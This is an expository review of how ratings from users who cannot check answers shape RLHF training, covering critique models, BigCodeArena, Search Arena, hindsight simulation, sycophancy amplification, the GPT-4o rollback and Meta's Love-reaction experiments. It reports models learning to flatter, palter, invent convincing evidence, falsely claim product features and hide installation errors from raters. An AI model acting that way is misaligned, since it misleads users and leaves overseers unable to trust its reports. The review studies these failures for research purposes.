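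For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used oracle-rephrase, which splits an explanation into separate claims, has a stronger model check each one, and inserts a note wherever a claim is false or impossible to verify. The score rose by 0.026 to 0.086. The largest gain was on wrong answers from Llama 3.1 that had fooled the raters when they saw no explanation. Raters caught 29% of these with the original explanation and 51% with the notes.

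Using written criticism to help raters is an older idea. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms. Kirchner and colleagues, also at OpenAI, then tried to make the answers themselves easier to check. In their "prover-verifier games", a model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check, and people find them easier to check too.

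A critique is most useful to someone who can judge it. CriticGPT's reviewers were programmers, who could look at the flagged line and decide whether the bug was real. A lay reader who sees a model's note that a medical claim is false can only choose whether to trust it. If they trust it and click thumbs-down, their rating mostly repeats the model's judgment, which the developer could have used without asking the user.

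### Running the code

A program can be easier to judge by running it than by reading its code. BigCodeArena, a website for comparing models on programming tasks, was built around this difference. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two models write code for an online photo gallery. Both pieces of code look reasonable, but when they run, one produces an attractive grid of pictures and the other's result is worse.

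On the site, a user describes a program and two anonymous models each write it. The site runs both versions and shows the results at the same time so the faster model gains no advantage. The user can click through the programs, edit the code and run it again before voting. The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months, and Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from those in which the user had made at least two requests and the code had run.

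They then asked two programmers with more than five years' experience to judge 470 of these comparisons again. The programmers did not see the original votes, had to run all the code, and had ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. The two programmers agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, so the original votes matched an expert's judgment about as often as another expert's did.

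That is a good result, but many of the voters were not beginners. Zhuo and colleagues advertised the site in open-source communities and recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, most of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. They also collected no votes from people who had only read the code, so the study doesn't show that running the code produced the agreement.

They did make that comparison with language models as judges. Fifteen models predicted the users' votes, once from the code alone and once from the code, output and screenshots. Thirteen did better with the output. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8% when the options were a win for either side or a tie. The gains were largest for diagrams, where the result is visible, and generally smaller for problems in logic and algorithms. But the users had voted after seeing the programs run, so models that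 also saw the output would match their votes more often even if the output were misleading. The test therefore shows that seeing the output affects votes, but only suggests that it makes them more accurate.

People also spend little time on these tests. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which users tried out a program's interface, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. One user asked for an app to plan online events, entered a date and a placeholder name to see whether the form worked, and then asked for more emojis and brighter colours. Anyone could have done this check, but it would not have shown whether the app sends invitations in the right time zone or lets strangers read the guest list.

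### Citations

A citation seems to offer a similar check for factual answers, because the user can open the source and see whether it supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to citations on a website that compares models with access to web search. They collected about 12,000 votes between pairs of answers in seven weeks. Using a Bradley-Terry model with added terms for features such as length and the number of sources, they found that people tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

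For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also used a language model to split each answer into claims and classify the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The coefficient for supporting citations was 0.285 and the coefficient for irrelevant ones was 0.273. One standard deviation more of either kind raises an answer's chance of winning the vote in an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 57%.

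If users had opened and read the links, answers with irrelevant citations would probably have received fewer votes. The most likely explanation is that many users treat citations as a sign of quality and don't check them. However, the analysis only shows correlations. A model that searches widely may write better answers and also attach more irrelevant links, so users could have preferred its answers because they were better.

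Users' preferences among sources also don't clearly reflect a concern for checking. Answers did slightly worse when they cited Wikipedia and slightly better when they cited social media. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. In one comparison about sports news, the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information, so the user may have had a good reason to distrust the Wikipedia citation without opening it.

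Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was higher on BigCodeArena, as one would expect if a running program is easier to check than a page of cited claims. But some of the disagreement has nothing to do with checking, because many of the questions had no single correct answer and only the user knew what they had meant to ask.

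### Search engines and other tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training reward models with carefully checked preferences, provides better evidence that tools matter. The same annotators labelled data with and without tools, comparing pairs of answers under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also had a language model's notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, what a good answer would need, and how to judge that particular pair.

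In the third condition, the annotators followed a full checking procedure, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult chatbots, including specialised ones for mathematics or programming, but had to make the decision themselves. For each condition, Liu and colleagues added the labels to the same starting data, trained a reward model on the result and tested it on a range of benchmarks.

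| Data used to train the reward model | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | – |
| With labels from reading alone | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With labels from reading plus notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With labels from the full checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each condition used a different set of answers. Liu and colleagues had trained a reward model on each set beforehand to check that the sets were similar, and the scores were within 0.6 points of one another. The gain of 0.4 from reading alone could therefore be a difference between the sets, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. The same annotators worked in every condition, so the improvement can't be due to hiring better experts.

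The test measured the reward models, not the labels, so it doesn't show how often the annotators were right. It also can't separate the effect of the search engine from that of the chatbots or the stricter instructions. The annotators do seem to have done more than pass on the chatbots' opinions, since labels from language models without human help raised the score by only 0.1 points in a related test.

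Ordinary users have most of the same tools, but nobody requires them to use a search engine before they rate an answer. A developer could perhaps pay a few users to check an answer properly. That would yield far fewer ratings, and those users would be much like the paid annotators that user feedback is meant to supplement.

### Waiting for the consequences

Some answers are hard to check at first but easy to check later. Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice will find out what the television can do when they get it home. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the rating at that later point. A later rating depends much more on what happened than a rating at the end of the conversation, which depends on expectations that the chatbot can raise by exaggerating.

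Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people follow bad advice could harm them. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After a user has talked to the chatbot and made a decision, a language model predicts the probable outcome. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the chatbot. The language model does not have to see the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing it attractively.

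Their main experiment was a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer could not see the features and had to ask about them. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one product or none. Liang and colleagues scored each decision as follows:

- buying nothing scored 0;
- buying a product that did not meet the requirement scored −1;
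- buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

If the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 and the customer bought another suitable one for $1,250, the score was 0.8.

A large language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons per task as training data. In one version it judged straight after the conversation, and in the other it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues then trained small chatbots on the two sets of judgements.

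Chatbots trained on immediate feedback satisfied customers but led them to make bad decisions on average. After reinforcement learning, one version of Llama 2 had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average score for the customers' decisions was −0.71. Since no decision scores below −1, at least 71% of the customers had bought something that did not meet their requirement. With hindsight feedback, average satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the average decision score was higher, at 0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the products had it.

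Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people. Each person used one chatbot to shop for a product that had to meet an assigned requirement, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
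|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot led people to much worse decisions. For that chatbot, Liang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a person's first rating and how well their decision turned out. The second ratings clearly differed between the two chatbots. In between, participants had learned only the one fact they needed, without becoming experts on televisions.

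There is also a theoretical argument for waiting. Suppose that consequences matter less the later they come, so that a benefit t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the evaluator sees the first N steps, then the part they have not seen can change the comparison between two courses of action by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst results possible in a single step. If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the total can be as high as 10. After 20 steps the unseen part could still make a difference of about 1.1, and after 50 steps only about 0.05. But if late consequences matter nearly as much as early ones, γ is close to 1 and the limit shrinks very slowly. Someone who takes advice about a pension may have to wait decades before their rating means much.

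The experiments were also well suited to the method. The outcome was easy to simulate because a table lists whether a television has 8K resolution. Even a weaker simulator, the small model being trained, gave decisions that scored 0.12 instead of 0.18. Simulating what happens to a patient who changes their medication would be much harder. Keeping the simulator away from the conversation removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead, but it doesn't make the simulator accurate. If both models wrongly treat a VPN as a way to remove spyware, the simulation will show the user as safe and the evaluator will approve the advice.

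The feedback used in training came from a language model, so training on real people's delayed ratings might not work as well. People might not come back to rate the answer. In the shop, participants who didn't buy anything got no new information, so they could not have found out whether the chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable product. Outcomes also depend on luck. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone to ignore chest pain, they will probably be fine a week later and may give the answer a thumbs-up.

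## What a model learns from ratings by people who cannot check

Raters who can't check an answer still rate it, and training uses their ratings along with everyone else's. How much this harms the model depends on whether their mistakes are random or shared. Random errors mostly cancel out when a developer pools many ratings, although they make it slower to find out which answer is better. Shared errors all go in the same direction, so pooling doesn't remove them, and they can change which answer is rated higher.

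### Random error and shared error

Suppose that raters know whether they approve of an answer, but click the wrong button a fraction e of the time. If a share a of them approve of the answer, the share who click thumbs-up is

e + (1 − 2e) × a

Suppose raters accidentally give the opposite of the rating they intended 20% of the time. An answer that 70% of them approve of then gets a thumbs-up from 62%, and one that 60% approve of gets a thumbs-up from 56%. The better answer still leads, but by 6 points instead of 10, and a developer would need about three times as many ratings to detect the smaller gap. The ratings become useless only if raters make this mistake half the time.

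An experiment at Meta suggests that this kind of error does little harm to training. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of chatbot replies and choose the more engaging one. They trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another on all the pairs, using one annotator's verdict chosen at random. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the first model predicted the verdict 70.9% of the time and the second 71.0%, compared with 66.8% before training. Removing the disputed pairs made almost no difference, perhaps because it also left less data.

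Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement among annotators. But even strict agreement would only remove errors that annotators disagree about. If all three prefer a wrong answer because it sounds more confident, the pair passes the filter.

An invented example shows the effect an error can have when many raters share it. A model can answer in a candid or a confident style. Its candid answers are right 70% of the time, and its confident answers are right 60% of the time. One rater in ten can check the answers, and approves 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The other raters can't check, and approve 60% of candid answers and 80% of confident ones, whether or not the answers are right.

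| Raters | Share of all ratings | Approve candid answers | Approve confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can check | 10% | 69.5% | 61.0% |
| Cannot check | 90% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 61.0% | 78.1% |

The raters who can check prefer the candid style, but the confident style wins easily overall, so training favours the less accurate style. With 100 ratings of each style, the confident style already comes out ahead more than 99% of the time, and collecting more ratings only makes the developer surer of the wrong conclusion. Giving more weight to the raters who can check could reverse the result, if the developer knew which raters those were.

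If the raters who can't check approve 70% of all answers regardless of style, their ratings still provide no evidence of correctness, but they no longer favour either style. Overall approval is then 69.95% for candid answers, the more accurate style, and 69.1% for confident ones. The gap is so small that a developer would need about 23,000 ratings of each style to be reasonably sure of it, compared with about 250 if all the ratings came from people who could check.

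A very small error shared by the raters who can't check can change which kind of answer wins. If they approved confident answers one percentage point more often than candid ones, they would cancel out the checkers' preference.

The pooled ratings in the original example contain some information about correctness. Confident answers get 81.5% approval when they are right and 73% when they are wrong, while candid answers get 63.5% and 55%. Being right raises approval by 8.5 percentage points, and sounding confident raises it by 18. A model would gain most by doing both, but changing its tone is presumably easier than making its answers correct more often.

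The assumption that people favour confident answers is realistic. In one study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed more factual errors when answers sounded assertive. But real raters don't fall neatly into two groups, and a confident style may sometimes be the more accurate one.

### How training enlarges a bias

Raters in the example approve 78% of confident answers and 61% of candid ones. A model trained on their ratings would not simply copy these proportions, because reinforcement learning looks for whatever scores highest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this enlarges a bias that is already in the ratings. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from a standard result about training that rewards high scores but penalises drift from the starting model. In the ideal case, the trained model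 gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(k × score)

where k is larger when the developer pursues the score harder and penalises drift less.

In the example, this produces a large shift. Suppose the reward model can distinguish the two styles but not right answers from wrong ones. If its score is the logarithm of the odds of approval, a confident answer scores about 0.83 higher than a candid one. A model that starts by using each style half the time would use the confident style 70% of the time after training with k = 1, and 98% of the time with k = 5, even though none of the raters asked for a model that is almost always confident. Its accuracy would fall from 65% to 63% with k = 1 and to about 60% with k = 5.

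Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, particularly on prompts in which the user reveals a false belief. They show that when training optimizes only weakly for the score, the model agrees with such beliefs more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. When training optimizes strongly, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make the model more sycophantic even if corrections score better on average.

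The size of the shift also depends on the starting model. Under gentle training, it is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the share of answers that agree with the user before training. This is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. Ratings therefore have less effect, at least at first, on a fact the model states consistently than on one where its answers vary. The questions on which its answers vary are often also difficult for users.

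Shapira and colleagues found that higher scores for agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested. To remedy this, they subtract a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop the model becoming more sycophantic than it was before training. This does not require estimating anyone's competence, but it only corrects a bias that the developer already knows about.

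The analysis doesn't depend on why raters favour answers that agree with them. They may be unable to tell that such an answer is wrong, or they may know and like it anyway. Weighting ratings by competence would help in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

### An experiment with raters short of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on imperfect judgements makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The study used two small, now well out-of-date models. One answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The other wrote programs for problems from APPS, which have an average of 34 tests each.

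For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. For APPS, they based the reward on only the two simplest tests, because people checking a program in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it.

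The researchers then had people judge answers the model gave before and after training, using 250 questions for each task. The 35 evaluators for QuALITY were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes for each answer. The ten evaluators for APPS were students with Python experience, and had ten minutes. They could run the programs and were paid more for correct verdicts.

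| | QuALITY, reward from judgements of arguments | QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

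The models barely became more accurate, but people approved more of their answers. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people approved, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the first reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. This is one of the two rates that define rater competence. It rose even though the evaluators' skills had not changed, because competence depends on the answer as well as the person. A developer who measured raters' competence on an old model could therefore overestimate it for a new one.

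The evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators had to rely on their tests. One wrong program passed all the tests its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. On QuALITY, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

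Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A challenge to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. During training on QuALITY, the program cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. The model therefore rarely had enough information to work out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check it. When Chandna and colleagues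 repeated the original training, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, which required a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall.

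Wen and colleagues responded that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often lack the time to read a long source. This is a reasonable way to study raters who can't check. But their paper described the training as standard and did not mention the missing passages, and most developers would consider it a mistake to use a reward model that isn't given the text.

In a way, the criticism makes the QuALITY experiment more relevant to user feedback, because the experiment is close to a pure case of training on judgements that can't depend on the truth. Training went better in the corrected run, where the judge had the passage. But the model being trained also received the full passage, so the run doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the better-informed judge.

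Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they don't know whether people would still have approved more wrong answers. They also did not retrain the programming model. The programming experiment had milder flaws. About 30% of its problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The APPS result is therefore probably the more informative of the two, since its reward was an incomplete check of the kind people actually carry out. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

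A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reports a similar pattern with different measures. After reinforcement learning, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a set of tasks called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Because the statements are true, paltering is especially hard to detect by checking facts.

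### Raters who see only part of what happened

A user may never see a mistake that they would be able to understand. Someone who asks a chatbot to search the web sees its summary, not the pages it read, and someone who asks a coding agent to install a program may see only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training does when ratings depend on such a partial view.

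In their theory, every course of events has a true value to the user, G. The rater sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and rates according to the value they expect, G_obs. The rater overestimates the result when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Standard training treats the ratings as if they were about G, so with enough data it finds the behaviour that looks best to raters, which is the one with the highest average G_obs.

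Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this behaviour can go wrong, comparing it with the behaviour that is truly best:

- deceptive inflation, in which raters overestimate the results by more on average, and the behaviour looks better to them;
- overjustification, in which raters underestimate the results by less on average, but the results are actually worse.

They prove that if the truly best behaviour isn't the one that looks best to raters, the trained model must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The trained behaviour looks better than the truly best one but has worse results, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. This gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can grow only if raters overestimate more or underestimate less, which are the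 two failures. Neither definition requires the model to intend to deceive anyone.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6 points to the user, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −5, because the user doesn't know what to fix. Not trying is worth 0. If installation succeeds half the time, trying with errors visible is worth 1 point on average and trying with errors hidden is worth 0.5.

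When an installation fails and the agent hides the error, the rater sees a log that doesn't mention the program. The rater might think the agent probably never tried to install it, and put the chance of a hidden failure at only 10%. They would then rate the result −0.5 instead of −5. Hiding errors would get an average rating of 2.75 and trying openly only 1, so training would teach the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, trying openly would get the higher average rating only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

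But a rater's suspicion can also teach a model to explain too much. In the example of overjustification, the log normally shows nothing when an installation succeeds, so a suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped the job. Training then teaches the agent to avoid this by printing a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. A chatbot might similarly pad an answer with sources and working to reassure a reader who only needed one line.

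The same failures can arise with DPO, which relies on the same ratings. They would disappear if raters knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about what they had not seen, but Lang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic. The theory assumes a single rater with fixed values, so it doesn't cover disagreements between raters.

One remedy is a training method that accounts for what raters saw and what they believed about the parts they didn't see. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters, whose beliefs they knew exactly, on four cases where standard training had failed. The method found the best behaviour in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because the ratings lacked the necessary information. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was set to hide errors,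 so the rater's choices can't show how much they would object to that setting.

With real users, a developer would also have to estimate what each person believed. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in this estimate do little harm if the ratings contain enough information. Weighting ratings by competence is simpler, because it requires only an estimate of how well each rater could judge. But it depends on some raters having seen the problem, so no choice of weights will reveal an error that the agent hid from everyone.

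### The GPT-4o update

Accounts from OpenAI and Meta show deployed models learning to seek users' approval, but they don't establish that this happened because users couldn't check the answers. The companies did not compare users who could judge an answer with users who couldn't, and people may give a thumbs-up to flattery even when they recognise it.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Its training had included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting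 sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI made them all at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But a small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the model because the users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

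The A/B test had relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added to the training. If users tend to favor agreeable answers, a test based on their approval is unlikely to expose that bias. A few testers with a different view of the model noticed something that the larger group had missed or didn't mind, much as the checkers in the invented example were right but outvoted. The comparison is loose because the testers were experienced model designers, and their doubts were about tone and style, not facts that ordinary users couldn't check.

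In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might help if the problem was that users rated advice before they could tell whether it was good. A person who is encouraged by a chatbot to quit their job may feel differently about the answer a month later.

### Love reactions at Meta

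Han and colleagues trained a model to earn more Love reactions, the hearts that users attach to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a Love reaction. They then combined its score with scores for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), both based on annotators' judgements. They trained three models this way, with weights on Love of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

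| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is only about 280 more hearts per million answers, while the helpfulness score fell by 16% and safety violations rose slightly. Violations rose about as much in the model with the smaller weight on Love, so they did not increase steadily with that weight.

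The model became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also learned to say goodbye, because answers containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get a heart. Users often give one when they end a pleasant conversation. The model with the largest weight on Love sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Users could see that this was wrong, so inability to check can't explain it. The reward model had learned that farewells and hearts occur together, but not that the users giving those hearts already wanted to leave.

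Han and colleagues' reward model predicted users' reactions very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions. But it seemed poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Users sometimes gave Love reactions to factual answers they thought were correct. However, most Love reactions were for warmth or encouragement, so the result may reflect what users mean by the reaction more than what they can judge.

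### Biases in thumbs-up ratings

Nie and colleagues' 2026 account of Meta's social chat models describes similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. The ratings favoured long answers over clarifying questions and rewarded flattery at the end of a conversation. The share of positive ratings also varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model trained to predict the ratings could do well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the quality of the answer. The model also gave too much weight to signs that the user had been happy earlier in the conversation.

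Like other shared errors, these don't average out, but they don't come from a lack of knowledge. A pharmacist who gives a thumbs-up while saying goodbye adds to the bias as much as anyone else. Weighting ratings by expertise would leave such biases in place unless the estimate of competence also accounted for when and why the person clicked.

Nie and colleagues also warn more generally against pursuing a score too hard. For the twelfth version of their model, one reward model, trained on users' conversations, scored the new answers higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time. Another, trained on conversations with internal testers, did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tested the new version with users, the average length or intensity of their engagement fell by 2.9%, and the share who engaged hardly changed. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above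 65% as a danger sign.

The main reward was based on annotators' preferences, so this failure did not come from thumbs-up ratings. The model also lost accuracy without users' ratings. The seventh version, which Meta trained before the public launch, scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose model that Meta reported as its baseline. Training a model to be engaging can apparently make it worse at other things, regardless of who rates its answers.

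Nie and colleagues used the thumbs-up model only to help rank candidate answers. This limits the damage, because the model writing the answers can't keep adjusting them to exploit the score. But Shapira and colleagues show that ranking can also increase a bias. If a model wrote four answers to each prompt, half of them confident on average, and a developer chose a confident one whenever possible, 94% of the chosen answers would be confident. At Meta, the thumbs-up score was only one part of the ranking, so its effect would have been weaker.

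## Estimating a rater's reliability from past ratings

To give more weight to people who can check answers, a developer first has to identify them. The direct way is to compare each person's ratings with gold labels, but few of the answers that users rate have one. Since the 1970s, statisticians have developed methods for a similar problem, in which several people label the same items and nobody knows the true labels. These methods use the raters' agreements and disagreements to estimate a reliability parameter for each person, which measures how closely their labels match the truth.

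### Inferring the truth and the error rates together

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in patients' medical records without knowing the patients' true responses. The procedure, called expectation-maximisation (EM), starts with a guess at the truth, usually the majority verdict. It estimates each observer's error rates as if that guess were correct, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

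With thumbs up and down, each rater has two rates to estimate, the approval rates for right and wrong answers that make up rater competence. Once the rates have values, the odds that an answer is right are

odds = prior odds × product over raters of [ P(rating | right) / P(rating | wrong) ]

The table shows one round of the procedure on invented ratings of ten answers.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority verdict | Chance that it is right after one round |
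|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | up | down | up | right | 100% |
| 3, 4 | up | up | down | right | 100% |
| 5 | down | up | up | right | 31% |
| 6, 7 | down | up | down | wrong | 17% |
| 8, 9 | down | down | up | wrong | 17% |
| 10 | down | down | down | wrong | 8% |

If the majority verdicts are correct, five answers are right and five are wrong. Ana approved 80% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, while Ben and Cleo each approved 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The prior odds that answer 5 is right are even. Ana's thumbs-down multiplies them by 0.2/1.0, and the two thumbs-up multiply them by 0.6/0.4 each, which gives odds of 0.45, or a 31% chance. The majority approved answer 5, but Ana's vote now outweighs the other two because of her record.

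After a few more rounds, the chance for answer 5 settles at about 18%, and Ben and Cleo's estimated competence falls to about zero, which is a harsh conclusion to draw from ten answers. The 100% figures are also suspicious. They arise because Ana never approved an answer that the majority rejected, so the procedure treats her approval as proof.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by starting with a weak assumption about every rater, equivalent to roughly eight earlier ratings of each kind of item, 60% of them correct. Adding those imagined ratings to the counts in the table lowers Ana's estimated competence after one round from 0.80 to 0.43 and gives answer 5 a 49% chance of being right. These estimates seem more sensible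 given so little evidence.

The formula multiplies the raters' evidence together, which is valid only if they make their mistakes independently. When raters share a mistake, the formula counts it several times.

### Difficult items and pairwise comparisons

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a rater is equally likely to make a mistake on every item with the same true label. Whitehill and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009). In their model, GLAD, the chance that a rater labels an item correctly is

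1 / (1 + e^(−a × b))

where a is the rater's ability and b is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 1 is right 95% of the time on an item with b = 3 and 62% of the time on one with b = 0.5. At b = 0, everyone is guessing. A mistake on a hard item therefore lowers a rater's estimated ability less than a mistake on an easy one. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, extend Dawid and Skene's model in a similar way, and also allow some items to separate good raters from bad ones more sharply than others.

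GLAD still assigns each item one difficulty for all raters, so it can't represent that a question about drug interactions may be easy for a pharmacist and impossible for most other people.

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, deals with pairwise comparisons. It adds to the Bradley-Terry model the term that the standard formula lacks, a reliability parameter η for the person who chose:

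P(rater prefers A) = η × P(A is better) + (1 − η) × P(B is better)

The two probabilities on the right come from the answers' scores. A rater with an η of 1 follows the scores, one with an η of 0.5 chooses at random, and one with an η below 0.5 tends to choose the worse answer. If the scores give A a 95% chance of being better, a rater with an η of 0.7 chooses A 68% of the time.

### Using the model as a second opinion

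EM fails if each item has only one label, because that label is also the majority verdict, so every rater appears perfect. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, got around this by training an image classifier on the labels and using its predictions in place of the majority verdict. Careless raters will disagree with the classifier more often than careful ones, because random labels contain no pattern for it to learn. They found that this works if each rater labels enough images, and that with a fixed budget, collecting one label each for many images works better than collecting several labels each for a few.

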